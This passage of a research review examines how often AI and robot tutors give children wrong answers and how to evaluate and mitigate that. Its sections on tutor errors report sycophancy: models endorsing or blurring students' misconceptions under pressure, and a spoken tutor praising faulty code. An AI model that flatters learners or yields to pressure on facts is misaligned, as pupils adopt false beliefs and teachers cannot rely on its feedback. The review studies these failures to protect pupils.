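| Haresamudram and colleagues | Adults | Robot or speaker, both on video | No |
| Arithmetic in Tanzania | Children of about 13 | The robot's role | Yes |
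| Circuits in Sweden | Students of about 18 | The robot's manner | Yes |

The available evidence suggests that a robot's body is more likely to affect what pupils say than what they believe. Adults have complied more with robots in the room, but a humanlike shape did not make adults trust Otto more, and the pooled results for children do not show that different bodies change competency trust. A robot might therefore get more pupils than a laptop would to agree aloud that an Arduino pin supplies 12 volts, without more of them believing it the next day.

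## How often language-model tutors are wrong, and in what ways

The harm a persuasive robot can do depends on how often it is wrong, and recent measurements differ widely. Reviewers in Britain found factual errors in about one in 700 messages from a typed mathematics tutor, while researchers in Germany found errors in about one in six replies from a spoken programming tutor. The two tutors had very different tasks, and a robot's task is closer to the spoken tutor's.

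### A typed tutor and a spoken tutor

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the online mathematics platform Eedi, describes a trial of LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model trained for teaching. The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. When a pupil in the tutoring group got a multiple-choice question wrong, a typed chat opened with either a human tutor or LearnLM. A qualified teacher read each of LearnLM's 3,617 draft messages before the pupil saw it and could edit or replace it. Pupils did at least as well with teacher-supervised LearnLM as with a human tutor alone.

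After the trial, the tutors reviewed the 926 drafts they had changed and found factual errors in five, or 0.1% of all drafts. One gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3. Another misreported a pupil's answer as "Certain" when it was "Impossible", and a third contained stray Chinese characters.

This result is close to a best case. The review covered only drafts a human tutor had changed, so it would have missed any error a tutor let through. LearnLM also had few chances to get facts wrong, because Eedi gave it the question, the pupil's wrong answer, the likely misconception and an explanation of the correct answer, and told it to ask short questions without giving the answer away. When a pupil asks a robot something nobody prepared for, the model has to supply the facts itself.

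*Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a spoken tutor with 23 German children aged 9 to 13. The children wore headsets and shared their screens with it while they made simple programs in Scratch, a visual programming language for beginners. Of its 1,170 replies about the work, 17.0% contained a central factual error, and another 19.1% were imprecise or left out something important. Nearly all the replies sounded clear and natural.

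Before the lessons, one of the researchers had tested the tutor in a quiet room, playing a pupil who made one typical mistake at a time. The share of replies with a factual error was similar there, at 15.3%. But among replies where a mistake was at issue, the tutor overlooked it in 15.7% in the quiet room and 61.5% in the classroom. These figures slightly understate the problem because the totals include replies about mistakes that didn't exist. Without those replies, the shares were 18% and 67%.

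A school that tested such a tutor in an empty office could therefore judge fairly well how often it states falsehoods but greatly overestimate how well it notices pupils' mistakes. The researchers couldn't tell whether the tutor had misheard the children or misread their screens. Google had also updated the model between the two tests, and a single unresolved mistake could count against the tutor in several replies.

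A related model did much better on typed tests. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the pupil's mistake in all of the written tutoring dialogues it was given, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek did so in 91.5% to 98.5%. All four were worse at locating the mistake, at 72.5% to 78%. However, a program did the scoring, and such programs are unreliable. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) reports that the best entries in a 2025 competition to automate such scoring achieved between 0.58 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement with human raters. Still, the contrast suggests that a model can recognise a mistake in writing but miss the same sort of mistake when working from a child's speech and a changing screen.

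Tutors have improved quickly. In 2023, nearly half of the solutions that Krupp and colleagues' physics students reached with ChatGPT were wrong. *StudentBench* (2026) reported that people preparing for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, learned as much from AI tutors in typed chat as from human tutors. Progress with spoken tutors is harder to judge. Jacobs and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a voice tutor that ran on an OpenAI model from October 2024, in which 28.6% of the tutor's feedback to programmers aged 14 and 15 was incorrect. The pupils and tasks were different, so the drop to 17.0% is only a rough sign of improvement.

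### Six kinds of error

A single error rate combines mistakes that affect pupils in different ways.

| Kind of error | Classroom example | Why a pupil may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact or calculation | The robot says that an Arduino pin supplies 12 volts | She doesn't know the right figure |
| Right answer with a false reason | It says that 16/64 equals 1/4 because the sixes cancel out | The answer is correct |
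| Correct step marked wrong | It tells her to redo a line of algebra that was right | She assumes that she slipped up |
| Wrong answer praised or agreed with | It agrees that heavy objects always fall faster | She already believed it |
| Misheard child | She asks about fifteen and it answers about fifty | The reply makes sense on its own |
| True but unsuitable answer | It teaches eight-year-olds a fourth state of matter when their test expects three | Nothing in the answer is false |

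Separate rates for different kinds of tutor error are scarce because benchmarks often count them together. The scoring rules in *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) treat marking a correct step wrong and confirming an incorrect one as the same fault. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) puts both in the same category as wrong calculations.

Neither the LearnLM team nor Jacobs and colleagues counted right answers with false reasons. The nearest figure is the 19.1% of spoken replies that were imprecise or incomplete. In one of these, the tutor said a cartoon cat had to go straight four times to walk in a square, but didn't mention the turns. A false reason can do more damage than a single wrong answer, because the pupil may use it again. A pupil who learns to cancel matching digits will correctly reduce 16/64 to 1/4, but will then wrongly reduce 13/36 to 1/6.

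In 4.1% of its replies, the Scratch tutor diagnosed a mistake that didn't exist. That is about 8% of the replies that didn't discuss a real mistake. It told one child to use a block that was already in the program.

Far more often, the tutor overlooked a mistake, and sometimes it also praised the faulty work. It told one child that the blocks were now nested correctly when they were not. Another child complained to someone in the room that the tutor said "that is great" when told about a fault. In other cases the tutor talked about something else.

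A tutor may also recognise a student's mistake and then back down. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested this with two models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each scripted dialogue, a student stated a misconception, the model replied, and the student pressed it to agree. The models endorsed or blurred the misconception in 14.1% of 4,529 replies to this pressure.

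The two models gave way at almost the same overall rate, but their rates differed by type of pressure. When students begged not to be told they were wrong, GPT-5.2 gave way in 18.1% of cases and Claude in 8.9%. When students defended the mistake with advanced jargon, GPT-5.2 gave way in 7.7% of cases and Claude in 17.9%. Both models gave way about one time in six when students appealed to class notes, which is probably the most likely of these pressures in a school.

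The true rates may be higher. The two models also served as judges, and the researchers settled every case where the models disagreed. When the researchers checked 98 cases where the models agreed, they found 10 more failures. If the other agreed cases contained missed failures at the same rate, the overall failure rate would be about 23%. But the dialogues were artificial, and newer models may fail less often.

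When a tutor agrees with a pupil's mistake, being wary of the tutor would do little to protect her, because she already held the mistaken belief.

The LearnLM trial suggests a rough upper limit of 8.6% for the share of drafts that were true but unsuitable. Human tutors edited that share of all drafts to improve factual or contextual clarity, which made up about a third of their edits, but many of these drafts may have been merely unclear. In one, LearnLM asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant on a graph, and the tutor instead asked how many students were in the class.

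Models may also misjudge a child's age. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) reports that Gemini and GPT-4o, working from transcripts, each classified more than half of a group of 8- to 11-year-olds as over 13. Their estimates were more accurate when they were given recordings. A robot that converts speech to text before passing it to the language model loses the information in the child's voice, but a school can avoid the problem by telling the system which year group it is teaching, as Eedi did.

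### Mishearing children

Researchers measure speech recognition by its *word error rate*, the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the speaker said. The best systems have error rates of about 5% for adults in everyday conditions but 11% to 18% for children, according to The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap*.

Speech recognition results vary a great deal with the children and the room. *KIRA* (2026) compared several recognisers on recordings of virtual tutoring sessions. The pupils in those sessions numbered 1,371 and were in grades 3 to 5, according to *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR* (2026). *Transcribing Children's Speech* (Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of Dutch children reading aloud. *Child Speech Recognition in Human-Robot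 Interaction* (Janssens, Verhelst and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of 11 children aged about five at an English primary school.

| Speakers | Word error rate of general systems | Best rate after training on children's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Grades 3–5, tutoring sessions | 13.9–38.1% | 8.8% |
| Dutch, aged 7–11, quiet recordings | 15.7–23.6% | 5.5% |
| Dutch third-graders, noisy recordings | 73.4–111.1% | 70.4% |
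| English, about five years old | 21.3–49.0% | Not tested |

Noise can't explain the whole difference between the Dutch groups, because the third-graders were still learning to read and mostly said single words. Even in the quiet recordings, the best model made at least one mistake in 27% of utterances. That figure matters more for tutoring than the share of words it got wrong (5.5%), because one wrong word can change the meaning of a question.

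Short answers, which pupils often give in mathematics, were especially hard to recognise. Without hints, Janssens and colleagues' systems recognised at best about half of the single numbers that the five-year-olds said. They often failed because the recording was too short for the program to detect any speech. Telling a system to expect a number raised the best result to 88%. A tutor may also mistake other words for numbers. *Inspecting Spoken Language Understanding from Kids for Basic Math Learning at Home* (2023) lists a case in which a recogniser turned "I am Genevieve" into "i'm twenty-two".

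A robot's body can make speech recognition worse. Janssens and colleagues got their worst results from the microphones inside the NAO robot, which are close to its motor and fan. A headset or table microphone would avoid most of that noise.

Speech recognition is improving. On the English recordings, the best system in 2017 got about 20% of sentences right, allowing for small grammatical errors, and the best in 2024 got 60%. In a 2026 competition, DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti*, the winners cut the error rate of the best existing model for children's speech by more than half. A language model can also correct some mistakes from context, but context gives no sign that "fifty" is wrong if the question still makes sense.

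Judging a child's pronunciation is harder than working out what she said. *PEDBench* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly identified 74.8% of the speech sounds in recordings of children and 89.9% in recordings of adult actors. A robot that teaches pronunciation could therefore often tell a child that a correct sound was wrong.

Mishearing does the least harm when the robot says it did not understand. Parreira, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Calling for Backup*, had a remote-controlled robot tell children aged 8 to 10 "Sorry I do not understand" three times in a row. Many became frustrated, but their ratings of its competence and trustworthiness did not change significantly. These failures were obvious and only delayed the children. If a robot mishears a question and fluently answers a different one, the child may take that as the answer to her own.

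### Fast replies, small models and spoken answers

A text-based tutor can take several seconds to reply without seeming broken. When people talk to a machine, they tolerate a delay of about 0.7 to 1 second, according to research that Janssens and colleagues cite. Their most accurate speech recogniser needed a graphics processor to transcribe a short sentence in under a second, but large models of that type took about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor.

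A school that wants its robot to work offline, perhaps to protect pupils' data, may therefore have to buy better hardware or use a smaller model. Smaller models were generally less accurate in Janssens and colleagues' tests, but training on children's speech can make up for this. In the quiet Dutch recordings, a small recogniser with such training got 8.9% of words wrong, while one six times as large without it got 16.9% wrong. The language model that writes the replies involves a similar trade-off, because working through a problem before answering can prevent mistakes but takes time.

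Other builders rely on an internet connection. In *Teachy Mini*, Vonschallen, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) connected a small desktop robot for university students to OpenAI's large real-time speech model. They also let it search lecture slides and instructed it to say when it was uncertain. The robot still has to determine within moments whether the slides answer the question.

A robot that replies too quickly may answer a question before the child has finished asking it. Parreira and colleagues had their robot interrupt some children and ask something else. Of the 25 children whose reactions they could analyse, 21 moved on to the new question. A pupil interrupted by a robot tutor may likewise accept its reply without explaining that she meant something different.

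The need to reply quickly also prevents the kind of supervision that LearnLM had. A teacher can read a typed draft before a pupil does, but can't vet a spoken reply that has to start within a second. A spoken reply is also harder for the pupil to check, because she can't reread it and has to remember it to compare it with her textbook. The Scratch tutor's typical reply was 34 words long, and the children's was six. Taking notes, as the San Diego pupils did, helps pupils remember what a robot said but doesn't show whether it's true.

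Recognising children's speech is harder in languages with few recordings of children. *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026) describes an app for reading practice in Bambara, a language of Mali, that observers judged suitable for continued use in nine of ten classroom trials. Even after extra training, the app's speech recogniser made most of its errors with children under ten. There seem to be no comparable figures for Swahili-speaking children. The Tanzanian experiment can't provide them, because Rutatola and colleagues gave GPT-4 the correct answers in advance.

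### Why rare errors can be easier to accept

Trusting an accurate tutor can be sensible even for a pupil who has worked out her own answer. Suppose a pupil gets 90% of a certain kind of sum right, her tutor gets 99% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 sums, the tutor will be right and the pupil wrong about 99 times, and the reverse will happen about 9 times. The tutor is right in 11 out of 12 of these disagreements, so the pupil does well to accept the tutor's answer. But if she always accepts it, she will also accept all of the tutor's errors.

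If the tutor were right only 80% of the time, the pupil would be right in 180 of their disagreements and the tutor in 80, so she should keep her own answer. Pupils can therefore be sensible to accept most of a tutor's errors when errors are rare, and to reject most of them when errors are frequent.

Pupils respond in this way only if they know roughly how accurate the tutor is. In the Scratch study, a video had warned the children that the tutor could make mistakes, and about a sixth of its replies contained a factual error. Yet nine of the 23 children said they trusted its answers to always be correct, and only seven said they had noticed it making mistakes or talking nonsense.

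Even when it does make pupils more careful, they may end up with more false beliefs. The number they adopt depends on both rates:

*false answers adopted = statements × error rate × error acceptance rate*

The figures below are invented to show how this works. Each tutor gives a pupil 200 checkable statements a month.

| | More accurate tutor | Less accurate tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of statements that are wrong | 1% | 5% |
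| Wrong statements | 2 | 10 |
| Share of wrong statements accepted | 75% | 30% |
| False answers adopted | 1.5 | 3 |

The pupil with the less accurate tutor is much more vigilant, but she adopts twice as many false answers. To adopt as few as the other pupil, she would have to accept only 15% of her tutor's errors. If 17% of the statements were wrong, as with the Scratch tutor's replies, she could accept no more than about 4% of the errors.

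A school that looked only at acceptance rates would choose the wrong tutor here, but accuracy alone can also mislead. If a third tutor were wrong in 2% of its statements and its pupil accepted 30% of the errors, she would adopt 1.2 false answers a month. That is fewer than with the first tutor, even though the first tutor makes half as many mistakes.

The school experiments with robots measured acceptance but did not vary how often the robot was wrong, so nobody knows how steeply acceptance falls as errors become more common. The calculation also counts every false answer equally, even though a wrong date may lose a pupil one mark and a false rule about fractions can spoil every sum she uses it in.

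## Ways to make pupils check the robot, and what they cost

A school can reduce the number of wrong answers its pupils adopt by making the tutor more accurate or by helping pupils reject its mistakes. Making pupils trust the robot less is a poor way to help them, because they will also reject its right answers. A good intervention lowers acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones.

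In the Swedish circuit experiment, the robot's errors led students to change 34 right answers to wrong ones, but its corrections fixed 83 wrong answers, so students finished with 49 more right answers than at the start. The table compares this result with what two hypothetical measures would have produced.

| | Wrong answers put right | Right answers given up | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 83 | 34 | 49 |
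| General distrust halves both | About 42 | 17 | About 25 |
| Better checking halves only the second | 83 | 17 | 66 |

If students had distrusted the robot in general, they would have been protected from half of its errors but lost half of the benefit of having it. With a more accurate tutor, they would lose more.

### A robot that shows doubt

A robot could show pupils which answers to check by sounding unsure of them. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Li and colleagues in which learners adopted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty. But hesitation also made the Swedish students less willing to accept a right answer, so the benefit depends on when the robot hesitates.

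Suppose a robot gives 100 answers, five of them wrong, and sounds unsure about ten. If those ten include four of the wrong answers, a pupil who checks only the ten will find four mistakes. If the robot sounds unsure at random, she will find half a mistake on average, and she may trust the remaining mistakes more because the robot sounded sure of them.

A language model's tone is a poor guide to its accuracy because designers can set the tone separately. On the platform that Ozturk and colleagues built, one control made a chatbot sound more or less certain, while a separate bar showed the model's confidence in each answer. For a robot's voice to be a useful guide, it would have to reflect a confidence measure like the one shown in the bar, and that measure would have to be accurate.

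### What children think makes a chatbot trustworthy

Ozturk and colleagues had 115 learners aged 8 to 18 build 119 chatbots in workshops. The children wrote rules for their chatbots, chose their personalities and set how confident, open about their limits, formal and assertive they should be. The researchers identified the children's design rules from interviews and from worksheets completed by the older pupils. One was that a chatbot's confidence should match its accuracy. A high-school student had noticed that a very confident and assertive chatbot kept defending a wrong statement, but accepted a correction when both settings were at medium. Medium settings may not be a complete solution, since a chatbot that gives way easily could also abandon a right answer.

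Many children did not apply the rule to their own chatbots. On a scale from 1 to 3, average confidence was 2.68 for the youngest group, 2.62 for those aged 10 to 13 and 2.29 for those aged 14 to 18. The oldest group made chatbots that were more open about their limits. The groups attended different workshops, so age may not explain the difference.

Middle-school pupils built 34 hobby chatbots, ten of which were meant to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil called a deliberately wrong chatbot "pretty trustworthy" because it did what it was meant to do.

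A kind manner also made chatbots seem more trustworthy, especially to younger children. One pupil said a rude-sounding chatbot would not seem trustworthy, and a teacher described young children deciding they couldn't trust a character who had eaten a whole picnic. Children could therefore trust a warm robot tutor for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Ozturk and colleagues suggest letting children compare a nice chatbot that gives wrong answers with a cold one that gives right answers, but they have not tested this.

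The workshops may have misled pupils into thinking that clear instructions are enough to prevent errors. The platform secretly replaced correct replies with plausible false ones when a child's instructions were vague, and stopped once the instructions were clear. One pupil said that telling the chatbot to double-check its information had "helped a lot". Better instructions can't be relied on to prevent errors in an ordinary language model.

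### Warning pupils that the robot can be wrong

Rutatola and colleagues suggest telling pupils in advance that the robot may make mistakes and that they should check its answers. They did not test this, and the available evidence suggests that a warning alone does little. Many children in the German Scratch study said they always trusted the tutor's answers, even though a video had warned them. Ozturk and colleagues' older pupils reported knowing more about AI errors after the workshops, but many had still built chatbots that sounded certain. The researchers conclude that teaching children that AI can be wrong may not be enough to make them check it. Neither study had an unwarned group, so the warnings may have helped a little.

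A general warning also doesn't tell pupils which answers to check. If a tutor is right 99 times in 100, a pupil who checks everything will do about 100 checks for each mistake she finds, and she will probably give up long before she finds one. A more specific warning might work better. The Scratch tutor overlooked most of the children's mistakes in the classroom, so a teacher could have told them to run their programs even when the tutor said the programs were correct.

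Rutatola and colleagues also raise the objection that, under their own proposal, pupils may learn less from a tutor they cannot fully trust. A beginner has to accept some things before she can judge others, and it is hard to follow an explanation while doubting every step. People do learn from fallible teachers and from textbooks with misprints, so learning can't require complete trust, but it is still unclear how far trust can fall before learning suffers. An experiment could settle this by comparing how much warned and unwarned pupils learn from the same tutor. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

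### Telling children that the robot has no mind

If children believe a robot partly because they think it has a mind, as the embodiment view holds, telling them it has none should make them more careful. Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) tested part of this idea in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, with 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine. Each child spent about 12 minutes with a NAO robot that told a story, danced and played a guessing game. An experimenter interrupted 14 times, telling half of the children that the robot could not think, feel or want anything, and the others unrelated facts about subjects such as fairytales. To make the point to the first group, she turned the robot around, and it kept talking with its back to the child.

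The explanations greatly changed how the children saw the robot but had less effect on their trust. Children who heard the explanations gave the robot an average of 1.60 on a five-point scale of how far it could think, feel and choose for itself, while the others gave it 3.53. Average trust was 3.89 among those who heard the explanations and 4.33 among the others. The two groups felt about equally close to the robot.

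These questions, about whether the robot was honest and could keep a secret, measured social trust. The robot gave no wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations would help children reject errors.

Later results were mixed. In *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot itself gave this information to some of 276 children. Those children trusted it less and also felt less close to it. In *The wizard and I* (2022), van Straten, Peter and Kühne let some of 168 children see that a person was controlling the robot. Those children thought it was less independent and less human, but trusted it as much as the others did.

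Telling children about a robot's limitations may do little harm to their friendship with it. The University of Amsterdam's *Children and robots future friends* (2021) reports van Straten's conclusion that children may see a robot as a potential friend even when they know its limitations, so adults may not need to deceive them. The loss of closeness in the 2023 experiment suggests that honesty may still weaken the friendship somewhat.

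It is less clear that this kind of honesty would make pupils check facts. Pupils are right to trust calculators, which have no mind either. The Dutch experimenter also told children that robots can only say what is in their computer, and demonstrated this by having the children give an answer for which NAO had no suitable reply. A robot using a language model would probably have found one. A child who thinks that people wrote all of a robot's sentences in advance might also assume that somebody checked them.

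### Letting the child be the teacher

The Tanzanian pupils gave up about as many right answers with a robot presented as a peer as with one presented as a tutor. A larger change is to make the robot a novice that the child teaches, which gives her a reason to expect mistakes and look for them.

Palo Alto University's *How Robot Errors Impact Children's Teaching and Learning* describes an experiment in which children aged 8 to 11 taught a robot to classify things. The children taught less when the robot made no mistakes. Those who explained more also learned more, except when the robot made mistakes on what they had already taught it but got new material right. Errors may therefore be useful when they resemble a learner's, but a language model's often don't, since it can fail at easy problems and solve harder ones. The children who explained more may also simply have understood the material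 better.

Children who teach a robot may still misjudge its work. *Comparing a Robot Tutee to a Human Tutee in a Learning-By-Teaching Scenario* (Serholt, Ekström and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Chandra and colleagues in which children aged seven to nine taught a robot to write. The children thought the robot's writing was improving equally well whether or not it was.

In Serholt and colleagues' own experiment, Swedish sixth-graders taught a mathematics game to a robot and, in a separate session, to a third-grader. They enjoyed both about equally, but they found the robot harder to communicate with and needed more help from their teacher when teaching it. Serholt and colleagues also cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which children learned less from a novice robot than from one that acted as a tutor or switched between the two roles. Rutatola and colleagues decided against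 the novice role because pupils cannot teach problems they don't know how to solve. The novice role therefore suits practice better than new material, where pupils are most likely to miss a tutor's errors.

### Answering first, with a teacher reading the record

A pupil who gives an answer and a reason before the robot speaks has something to compare with its reply. This alone is weak protection, because the pupils in Tanzania and the students in the circuit experiment had all answered before the robot contradicted them. The Tanzanian peer robot also asked for the pupil's reasoning first, with no better result. But these experiments had no group that heard the robot's answer first, and such a group might have done worse.

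Asking for reasons takes time. Sessions with the peer robot averaged almost 36 minutes, compared with 19 for the tutor, partly because the peer also allowed an extra round of discussion. The longer sessions brought no visible gain in learning. Scores on the hard problems rose by 1.44 points out of five with the peer and 2.02 with the tutor, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the four teachers still preferred the peer because pupils discussed their ideas with it more freely.

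Having pupils answer first also helps a teacher find the robot's mistakes afterwards. The Tanzanian system saved each pupil's first answer, the robot's answer, the pupil's final answer and the conversation. A teacher who read only the cases where a pupil changed an answer would have read 36 cases instead of 216 and found all 26 right answers that pupils gave up. Reading every message would take far longer. Vonschallen and colleagues analysed three half-hour lessons in which their desktop robot, Teachy Mini, produced about 55 messages per lesson. At that rate, one lesson for each pupil in a class of 25 would produce nearly 1,400 messages.

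The shortcut fails when pupils have no answer to begin with, such as when they ask what voltage an Arduino pin supplies. It also finds mistakes only after pupils have heard them, so the teacher still has to correct them.

### Giving pupils fewer errors to catch

Vonschallen and colleagues tried to get the robot to make fewer errors. They tested two versions of the same robot, both running the same language model, with 24 students and recent graduates with an average age of 31. One version, Teachy Mini, could search the lecture slides, was told to cite them and asked the learner questions. The other had no access to the slides and mostly gave explanations. Each participant had a printed copy of the slides.

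The researchers checked three transcripts from each version. Teachy Mini made no false statements, while the other robot made ten, in 6.1% of its messages. Teachy Mini also made fewer claims (81 against 130), but at the other robot's error rate it would still have made about six false ones. With only three lessons for each version, one unusual lesson could account for much of the difference.

Teachy Mini also made checking easier by linking 81.5% of its claims to a slide that the learner had on paper. However, it failed to correct five of the learners' 15 wrong or partly wrong answers. This may be because the researchers had instructed it to acknowledge the learner's reasoning and avoid rejecting a wrong answer directly.

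The evaluation mainly measured perceptions. Participants rated Teachy Mini's behaviour as more responsible than the other version's (5.49 out of 7 compared with 4.47). The researchers also asked whether the robot had spread false information, but a learner who believed an error could not have reported it. Scores on a seven-question test rose by 0.75 points with Teachy Mini and did not rise with the other version, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers did not test whether participants had accepted either robot's mistakes.

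### Tests with children and real errors

Of the measures described here, only the warning has been tried with children whose tutor was making its own mistakes, in the Scratch study. Researchers planted the errors in Tanzania and in Ozturk and colleagues' workshops, and Teachy Mini's learners were adults. In *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues examined whether primary pupils can identify mistakes that ChatGPT generates. That is a necessary first step, but a school also needs to know whether a measure helps pupils reject such mistakes while still accepting the tutor's right answers, and none of these studies has shown that any of the measures does.

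## What an evaluation of a robot tutor should measure

A randomised trial could show whether pupils accept more errors from a robot than from a laptop, and whether any safeguard helps. Researchers would give pupils the same tutor in several forms, plant the same mistakes in each, and test the pupils again weeks later without the tutor. A full trial would need well over a thousand pupils. Regulators in New York, England and the European Union have begun to set rules for AI in schools but have not asked for this kind of evidence.

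### Five forms of the same tutor

The researchers would randomly assign each pupil to one of five tutors.

| Tutor | What the pupil meets | What this form adds |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words on a laptop | Nothing (the starting point) |
| Voice | The same words from a loudspeaker | Speech in place of print |
| On-screen character | The same voice, with a moving face and body on a laptop | Humanlike appearance |
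| Robot | The same voice and movements from a machine in the room | Physical presence |
| Human teacher | A person who gives the same answers | A real mind and an adult's authority |

The on-screen character should be an animation of the robot, so that its appearance isn't another difference between the groups. The human teacher provides a baseline. If pupils accept 40% of a robot's errors but 60% of a person's, the robot is a smaller problem than it would seem without the comparison. The human teacher should be a stranger to the pupils, because their own teacher may struggle to regain their trust after giving wrong answers on purpose.

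All five tutors would follow the same script. Pupils in every group would enter their answers on a tablet, because speech recognition would introduce some errors in the voice and robot groups but none in the text group. In a similar setup in Sweden, González-Oliveras and colleagues used software that sent the robot each student's clicks, although the robot talked as if it had not received them.

The Swedish robot was wrong only about the two easiest questions, so the results don't separate the effect of a wrong argument from the effect of an easy question. Researchers can avoid this by having the tutor answer each question wrongly for some pupils and correctly for others.

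Suppose a pupil is asked what voltage an output pin on an Arduino Uno supplies. She enters an answer, or "don't know", and rates how sure she is. The tutor then gives its own answer and a reason for it. It tells most pupils the correct answer, 5 volts, and a few the wrong one, 12 volts. The pupil then answers again, aloud to the tutor on half of the questions and privately on a tablet on the others. The tablet never shows whether an answer is correct. If she agrees with the tutor's errors more often aloud than in private, some of her agreement is conformity.

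About four weeks later, an adult the pupil has not met gives her a written test in another room. The test repeats some of the questions and adds new problems that depend on the same facts.

Some questions should cover material the pupil got right in a pretest, to measure whether she will give up something she knows when the robot makes an error. Others should cover material that is new to her, to measure which of the robot's errors she absorbs when she has nothing to compare them with.

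Testing pupils aged about 7, 11 and 16 would help fill a gap in the evidence, since Flanagan's word game included nobody between the age of seven and adulthood. Ten sessions over a term would let the robot's novelty wear off and give pupils time to learn how often each tutor is right. The Tanzanian pupils answered nine questions in about 19 minutes with the tutor robot, so ten sessions would allow roughly 100 questions. The tutor could get 5 of them wrong for half of each group and about 20 wrong for the other half. That would show how steeply acceptance falls as errors become more common.

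Time with the robot is the main practical limit. Ten 20-minute individual sessions for each of 320 pupils would take about 1,070 hours. One robot working five hours a day would need 213 school days, more than a typical school year. The authority would have to borrow several robots or settle for fewer sessions.

Some pupils will also drop out. In the Swedish study, 47 students signed up and 40 came. The researchers had balanced the three groups by ability, but after the absences one group averaged 7.4 out of 19 on the earlier test, compared with 8.4 and 8.9 in the other two. A trial that lasts a term will lose more pupils than that, and its researchers need to check whether one form of tutor causes more of them to leave.

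### Six results to report

If the researchers report only how many errors pupils accept, a useless tutor could look safe, because pupils who ignore everything it says accept no errors. The researchers should publish six results for each group.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Of the tutor's wrong answers that differ from the pupil's own, the share she adopts |
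| Acceptance of right answers | The same share for the tutor's right answers |
| Errors noticed | The share of wrong answers that she privately marks as doubtful |
| Errors reported | The share of wrong answers that she challenges or tells a teacher about |
| False beliefs retained | The share of the tutor's wrong answers that she gives weeks later, minus the share among pupils who never heard them |
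| Net learning | The change in her score between the tests before and after, both taken without the tutor |

An evaluation should count the errors pupils notice separately from the errors they report, because a pupil may spot an error and keep quiet. A private button on the tablet, labelled "I think this is wrong", would record what she notices. Researchers would also have to count how often she presses it when the robot is right, or a pupil who pressed it every time would seem to notice every error. The button may remind pupils to check the robot's answers, so only half of each group should have it.

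The subtraction in the fifth row is needed because pupils can arrive at the same wrong answer by themselves. Suppose 40% of pupils who heard the tutor say "12 volts" write it in the later test. If 15% of pupils who never heard it also write it, perhaps because they are thinking of a car battery, the tutor accounts for only 25 of the 40 percentage points.

Pupils' scores with the tutor present are a poor measure of learning. The Swedish students' first answers were in line with their results on a test a month earlier, but their final answers, given after the robot had spoken, were not significantly related to those results. A mark based on the final answers would have reflected the robot's influence more than the student's knowledge.

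Questionnaires can't replace these measures either. The Swedish students rated the robot's correctness at 3.9 out of 5, which the researchers treat as 78%, close to the true figure of 75%. The questionnaire had hinted that the robot made mistakes, but the students still judged its overall accuracy well. Yet they had accepted most of its errors, so pupils can have a fair idea of how often a tutor is wrong without being able to tell when it is wrong.

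### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A pupil who cannot tell good arguments from bad may accept as many errors as one who can but gives the tutor the benefit of the doubt. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, provides separate measures of a pupil's ability to tell good arguments from bad and their tendency to accept what the tutor says.

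The theory assumes that the pupil finds each of the tutor's answers more or less convincing. Right answers are more convincing on average, but some wrong ones are more convincing than some right ones. *Discrimination*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between these two averages, measured in standard deviations. If it is zero, she cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The *criterion*, written c, is how convincing an answer has to be before she accepts it. A criterion of zero is halfway between the two averages, and a negative one means that she leans towards accepting answers.

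*d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)*

*c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]*

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

When the Swedish students disagreed with the robot, they accepted 83 of its 94 right answers (88.3%) and 34 of its 45 wrong ones (75.6%). These shares convert to z-scores of 1.19 and 0.69. Discrimination is 1.19 − 0.69 = 0.50, and the criterion is −½ × (1.19 + 0.69) = −0.94.

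A d′ of 0.5 is low. Unbiased students with this d′ would accept about 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The criterion shows a strong bias to accept, since students rejected an answer only when it fell almost a standard deviation below the midpoint. The robot was wrong in only half of the 22 cases where students held out against it.

The bias did them no harm overall, because the robot was right in most of the disagreements. If they had accepted all its answers, they would have gained 94 right answers and lost 45, for a net gain of 49, the same as they actually achieved. If they had dropped the bias without getting better at spotting errors, they would have gained only about 38. To gain more than 49, they needed to be better at telling the robot's right answers from its wrong ones.

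The same calculation gives a sharper description of the two hypothetical safeguards considered earlier, general distrust and better checking.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 88% | 76% | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| General distrust halves both | 44% | 38% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Better checking halves only wrong answers accepted | 88% | 38% | 1.5 | −0.4 |

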